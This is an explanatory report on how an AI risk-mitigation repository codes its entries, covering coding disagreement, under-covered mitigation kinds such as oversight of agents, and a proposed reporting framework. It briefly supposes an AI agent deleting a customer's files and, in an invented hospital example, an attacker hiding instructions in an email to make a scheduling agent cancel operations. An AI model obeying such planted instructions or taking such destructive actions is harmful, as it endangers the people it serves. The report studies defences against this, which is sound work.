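The new taxonomy separates these with two axes. The mitigation domain is what a mitigation aims to achieve, and the instrument is how it brings change about. (A mitigation domain is not the same as a risk domain, which is one of the seven broad classes of harm in the risk catalogue.)

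To stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, a developer could remove the agent's deletion tool, a manager could require staff to check each deletion, or a legislature could make the company pay for lost files. These mitigations share an aim but use different instruments. The second axis is useful because instruments fail in different ways. Staff might skip the required checks, for example, but that wouldn't matter if the agent had no deletion tool. If every mitigation with a given aim were a change to a model's software, no mitigation for that aim would be left when a company declined to make the changes.

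About 55% of the mitigations, or some 1,210, act on AI systems. In the 2025 draft, the technical and security category had only 12% of the entries, but much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Testing an AI system, restricting who can use it and monitoring it after release also act on the system, but the 2025 taxonomy put them under operational processes. If testing, data governance, access management, staged deployment and monitoring are added to the technical category, the 2025 share rises to 44%. So the difference between 12% and 55% doesn't show that authors have become much more interested in technical mitigations.

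### One entry coded on every dimension

Besides the two axes, the repository codes each mitigation for the actor responsible, the stage of the AI system's life, the risk it addresses and its risk management function, making six codes in total.

MITRE ATLAS, the database of attacks on AI systems, contains a mitigation that requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions. The table shows one possible coding of it. The entries are in plain words and are not the MIT team's own codes. The last column gives an answer another careful coder might prefer.

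| Dimension | Question | Possible code | Another coder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation domain | What does it aim to achieve? | Oversight of autonomous agents | Security of the AI system |
| Instrument | How does it bring change about? | It changes the system, which now stops and waits for approval | It changes what staff have to do |
| Actor | Who is responsible? | The deployer, which runs the agent | The developer, which builds the approval step |
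| Lifecycle stage | When does it apply? | While the agent is in use | During design |
| Risk addressed | What harm is it for? | Attacks on AI systems | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Risk management function | What part does it play? | Reducing the risk | Monitoring |

Coders can fill in the row for risk according to what the source covers or what the mitigation could do, and this choice affects the whole catalogue. ATLAS deals only with attackers, so a coder who follows the source will choose attacks on AI systems. But an approval step also stops an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, so a coder who considers what the mitigation could do would add misalignment and several other risks. If different coders follow different rules, some risks will have more mitigations than others only because of who coded them.

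Small disagreements add up across six dimensions. If two coders agreed 80% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would give a mitigation the same six codes only 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). They would match on any given pair of dimensions 64% of the time. Searching the catalogue by one dimension is therefore more reliable than searching by several at once.

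Publishing the evidence behind each code lets users check the codes that matter. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their annual reports, released its 24,189 passages that mention AI with all their labels, the prompts that produced the labels, and a set of hand-coded passages. Someone who doubts a category can reread its passages or rerun the coding with a different prompt.

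### Who has to act

Developers are responsible for about 41% of the mitigations in the repository (roughly 900 entries), and deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, for about 33% (roughly 730). If each entry has one responsible actor, the remaining 26%, or about 570, are shared among everyone else, including governments, standards bodies, auditors, the companies that run data centres, and users.

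In 2025, Saeri and colleagues listed identifying mitigations for more actors as a next step, because the draft mostly concerned developers of the most capable models. The share of mitigations for deployers is an improvement for most companies. In the study of the 200 companies, Saeri and colleagues classified 186 as deployers and only 15 as developers of general-purpose AI, though a company could have more than one role. A typical large company has little use for advice on training a model safely, but it has to decide what to let a model do.

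The experts in the 2025 Delphi study assigned responsibility somewhat differently. According to the announcement of the results, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as regulators, government leaders and standards bodies. Developers also have the largest share of the catalogue. Under the assumption above, governance actors can have at most 26% of it, and that 26% also includes everyone else's share.

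This does not prove that governments have too few mitigations to choose from. One law can bind thousands of companies, while a framework for developers may list 80 practices, so governments and developers could be equally responsible without having equal numbers of entries. The counts also depend on the type of document, since a framework that tells organisations how to manage risk will have many entries for organisations and few for legislators. Proposals for legislators tend to be in policy papers and bills, and a list of frameworks may include few of these.

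In TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, Andrew Gamino-Cheong of the AI governance company Trustible said that the groups most vulnerable to many AI risks were also the least responsible for them. If he is right, it is reasonable for few mitigations to have users as the responsible actor, provided that other actors' mitigations protect users.

### Three thin kinds of mitigation

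Organisational accountability is the largest mitigation domain, with 13.4% of the entries, or almost 300. The two largest subcategories in the 2025 draft were "testing and auditing" and "risk management", with about 15% each.

Three kinds of mitigation each have under 2% of the entries, which means 44 at most:

- oversight of autonomous agents
- societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand disruption from AI and recover from it
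- stewardship of computing resources, which concerns the management of the chips and data centres that AI needs

The 2025 taxonomy had no subcategory for any of these, so nobody could have seen from it that they had few entries.

These three are thinly covered kinds of mitigation, which are easy to confuse with risks that have no mitigations. The table shows the difference with invented numbers of links between two risks and four kinds of mitigation.

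| Risk | Organisational accountability | Testing | Access control | Societal resilience | All links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 14 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 35 |
| Competitive dynamics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both risks | 16 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 37 |

Each column of the table is a category of mitigation, and each row is a risk. A column with few links shows a kind of action that people rarely propose, and a row with few links shows a risk they rarely propose anything for. The finding about the three categories with few links is about kinds of action. Societal resilience has only one link, but the risk it is linked to has 34 others. Competitive dynamics is a risk with only two links, both to the largest category of mitigation.

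A shortage of one type of mitigation can matter even when there are many of another type. Most mitigations against cyberattacks are meant to prevent the attack. If one succeeds anyway, a hospital needs a way to keep treating patients without its computers, and 34 preventive mitigations don't provide that. Whether the shortage is serious depends on how likely the preventive mitigations are to fail.

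#### Why oversight of agents is thin

The low count for agents is surprising because there seem to be plenty of ideas. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which looks at how companies that use agents affect the resilience of the society around them, calls the range of mitigations for agents "effectively unbounded". To narrow the range, it uses the recommendations that Madkour and colleagues gave high priority in a 2026 risk management profile for agents from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley.

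The profile is recent and covers one kind of system. Older frameworks were mostly written for models that answer questions, and their mitigations for agents may be a line or two. A single document could also nearly triple the category. Suppose the repository lacked a profile like this one, and adding it brought in 80 entries, as Barrett and colleagues' profile for general-purpose AI did in 2025. If all 80 counted as oversight of agents, the category would grow from 44 entries to 124, or 5.4% of the new total. The low share therefore reflects which documents the repository includes more than the state of the field.

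The gap in oversight of agents is still a concern. In the Delphi study, the experts rated deployers' responsibility for multi-agent risks at 4.7 out of 5, higher than for any other risk. Only one of the 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged these risks.

#### Why societal resilience is thin

Proposals about resilience tend to be addressed to governments and research funders. For example, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out ways for the United States to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Resilience is one of its seven areas, and there it recommends that the government speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption.

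They chose recommendations that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the severe risks never came about. Many resilience measures meet that standard, since a city that can keep its water running through a cyberattack can probably also do so through a flood. This may be another reason why frameworks for AI risk omit resilience. A water company's emergency plan reduces the harm from AI even if it never mentions AI, but a search for documents about AI would then miss it.

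#### Why stewardship of computing resources is thin

In this case the categories may have split up the mitigations. The 2025 taxonomy gave examples about computing resources under three subcategories. It listed disclosing how much computing power a model used under system documentation, notifying the government of a large training run under risk disclosure, and tracking energy use under environmental impact management. A coder who asks what each of these aims to achieve could still answer "transparency" for the disclosure and the notification, and only the remaining mitigations would then count as stewardship.

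### The gravest risks

None of the figures above counts mitigations by risk, so they don't show which of the seven risk domains or 24 subdomains has the fewest. Finding that out requires counting the database's entries by their risk codes. Without that count, the comparison with experts' judgements can cover only the kinds of mitigation.

The table lists the five risks that the Delphi experts expected to do the most severe harm and the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. Three risks are on both lists, so the table has seven. For each risk, the last column gives a kind of mitigation that could plausibly help but has few entries in the catalogue. These matches are judgements, and they don't show how many entries address each risk.

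| Risk | Among the five most severe | Above 10% with mitigations | A thin kind of mitigation that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Oversight of autonomous agents |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Societal resilience |
| Power centralisation | Yes | Yes | Stewardship of computing resources |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | No | Stewardship of computing resources |
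| False information | Yes | No | Societal resilience |
| Environmental harm | No | Yes | Stewardship of computing resources |
| Inequality & unemployment | No | Yes | Societal resilience |

Each of the seven is matched with a kind of mitigation that has few entries in the catalogue. Some of these matches are to be expected, because societal resilience is broad enough to help with nearly any large harm. The match with computing resources is more specific. A handful of companies own most of the data centres that can train the most capable models, and developers racing each other are partly competing for chips. Rules on who gets computing power, and on what terms, would act on both the concentration of ownership and the races, which a single developer's testing cannot do.

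Power centralisation will probably turn out to have few mitigations in the repository, once somebody counts them. The laws and policies in AGORA cover it very little, and so do companies' public documents. TechTarget argues that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity, misuse and national security, and slowly to fairness, transparency, effects on workers and the concentration of power. The documents in AGORA only partly fit this pattern, since transparency is among the subdomains they cover most. A low count for weapons and cyberattacks would be surprising, because many of the frameworks in the 2025 draft dealt with dangerous capabilities and security.

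The announcement of the Delphi results warns readers not to add up the experts' probabilities for the 24 risks, because the categories overlap. Counts of mitigations per risk, when people make them, can't be added up either if one mitigation can address several risks.

### How to read an empty cell

Suppose the full table, with the 24 risk subdomains as rows and the mitigation domains as columns, has no entry for false information under societal resilience. The gap has three likely explanations, and each calls for a different response.

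A gap may exist because nobody has proposed a mitigation. People tend to assume this explanation, and it is the only one that calls for new ideas.

The 47 documents may omit mitigations proposed elsewhere. For example, teaching schoolchildren to recognise fabricated videos would make a society more resilient to false information, but this is education policy, which falls outside the scope of a risk management framework for AI developers. Searching for other documents would fill this kind of gap.

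General mitigations may also be filed in another cell. For example, a public body that investigates AI incidents of every kind and publishes what it learns would help a society recover from a wave of false information, but a coder might reasonably file it under accountability and under no particular risk. The remedy is to reread the general entries. The coding also depends heavily on its purpose. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* treats companies' ordinary risk mitigations as indicators of how vulnerable a society is, how well it copes and how well it adapts, so it counts many actions that a general catalogue would put elsewhere as contributions to resilience.

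The general entries could distort the counts by risk more than anything else. Appointing a chief risk officer, for example, addresses no risk in particular, or all of them. Suppose the almost 300 entries under organisational accountability are all like this. If the coders link each one to all 24 subdomains, they add about 7,100 links, more than three times the number of mitigations in the catalogue, and every row looks well supplied. If they link these entries to no subdomain, the largest category disappears from the table and some rows look empty. Neither rule is wrong, but nobody can compare two catalogues that follow different rules, and a count by risk means little unless readers know which rule the coders used.

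Some cells will also be empty by chance. A category with 44 entries has fewer than two for each of the 24 subdomains. If each entry addressed one subdomain, and the entries fell at random, the chance that a particular cell stayed empty would be:

(23/24)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.15, or 15%

About four of the 24 cells in that column would then be empty even without any neglect. With 20 entries, about ten would be empty. Real proposals cluster around popular risks, so the number of empty cells would be higher. In a column with almost 300 entries, chance alone would leave almost no cells empty, so an empty cell there deserves more attention.

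Some empty cells do not need to be filled because the combination makes little sense. For example, there may be no useful way to reduce overreliance on chatbots through stewardship of computing resources.

Someone who wants to know whether a cell is a real gap could work through the cheap checks first:

1. Read the general mitigations and see whether any would apply.
2. Search the catalogue by the mitigation's likely names, in case a coder chose a neighbouring category.
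3. Search outside the 47 frameworks, including the literature of the field that would have to act, such as education or emergency planning.
4. Ask people who work on the risk whether they know of a proposal, and whether one would make sense.

If a cell is still empty after these checks, that is reasonable evidence that nobody has proposed a mitigation for it, at least where the searchers could look. The sources above already cover the third check for oversight of agents and societal resilience. Both areas have proposals outside the general frameworks, so their low counts do not show a shortage of ideas.

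### PRIMER, a reporting framework for authors

Much of the uncertainty in the coding comes from the source documents, which often don't state what a mitigation is for or who should carry it out. To address this, the MIT team proposes PRIMER, a reporting framework that sets out what authors should state when they propose a mitigation. If authors supplied this information, coders wouldn't have to infer it.

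The mitigation coded above shows how much a short name leaves out. "Require human approval for agent actions" could refer to any developer or deployer, any kind of agent and several risks. Here is an invented description that would settle nearly all of it:

*A hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations sets it up so that it cannot cancel one until a ward manager confirms. This is meant to stop an attacker who hides instructions in an email from making the agent cancel operations. It works only if managers read each request before confirming it. Nobody has measured how often they do.*

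The description gives the actor, the stage, the risk and the step in the chain of events that the mitigation blocks. It also gives a condition for the mitigation to work and the state of the evidence. Two coders using it would have little reason to disagree about who is responsible or which risk to record. They might still disagree about the instrument, since the approval step changes both the software and the manager's duties.

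A reporting framework can repair links that are weak because an author was vague, but it is less clear whether it can stop authors from claiming too much. People who propose a mitigation want it to look useful, and if a form asks which risks it addresses, they can name ten as easily as one. Requiring a separate explanation for each risk would discourage this. *The AI Risk Observatory* similarly counts a disclosure in an annual report as substantive only if the company names both how the harm would come about and a concrete response to it. For example, "Fraudsters can imitate our customers' voices, so we call back before large transfers" would count, but "We use AI responsibly and have strong oversight" would not.

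Even that rule allows some poor links. A bank could write that fraudsters imitate customers' voices and that it has therefore trained its staff in AI ethics. This names a mechanism and a response, but ethics training would not help a clerk recognise a cloned voice. Authors would also need to explain why the response acts on the mechanism, and a reader would have to judge the explanation.

NIST would have to write 1,218 statements to give a risk, an actor, a stage, a mechanism, a condition and some evidence for each of the 203 mitigations extracted from its profile. It might shorten its list instead, which could be an improvement. Authors might also fill in the forms by pasting the same few sentences under every entry, which would tell readers little.

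Evidence from company reports is mixed on whether voluntary reporting improves. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting which found that companies may disclose selectively instead of changing what they do. An advisory committee to the US financial regulator called companies' disclosures about AI "uneven and inconsistent". Most frameworks come from researchers, agencies and standards bodies, which have less to hide than companies do but also face less pressure from investors or regulators to fill in a form.

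PRIMER could make it easier for companies to report which mitigation addresses which AI risk, which they rarely do now. If the framework a company follows already links each mitigation to a risk, the company can repeat the link and add whether the conditions hold in its own case. The hospital, for example, would report how many cancellations its managers review in an hour. A regulator could compare that number with those of other hospitals, which is not possible when each one reports only "human oversight".

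The 2,206 existing mitigations keep their current descriptions unless their authors complete them or new editions replace them. The many links that are weak because nobody has tested the mitigation would also stay weak, since even a correctly completed description will often record that there is no evidence. Recording this would still be useful, because a person choosing between two mitigations for the same risk could see which had been tested, and a funder could see which trials to pay for next.
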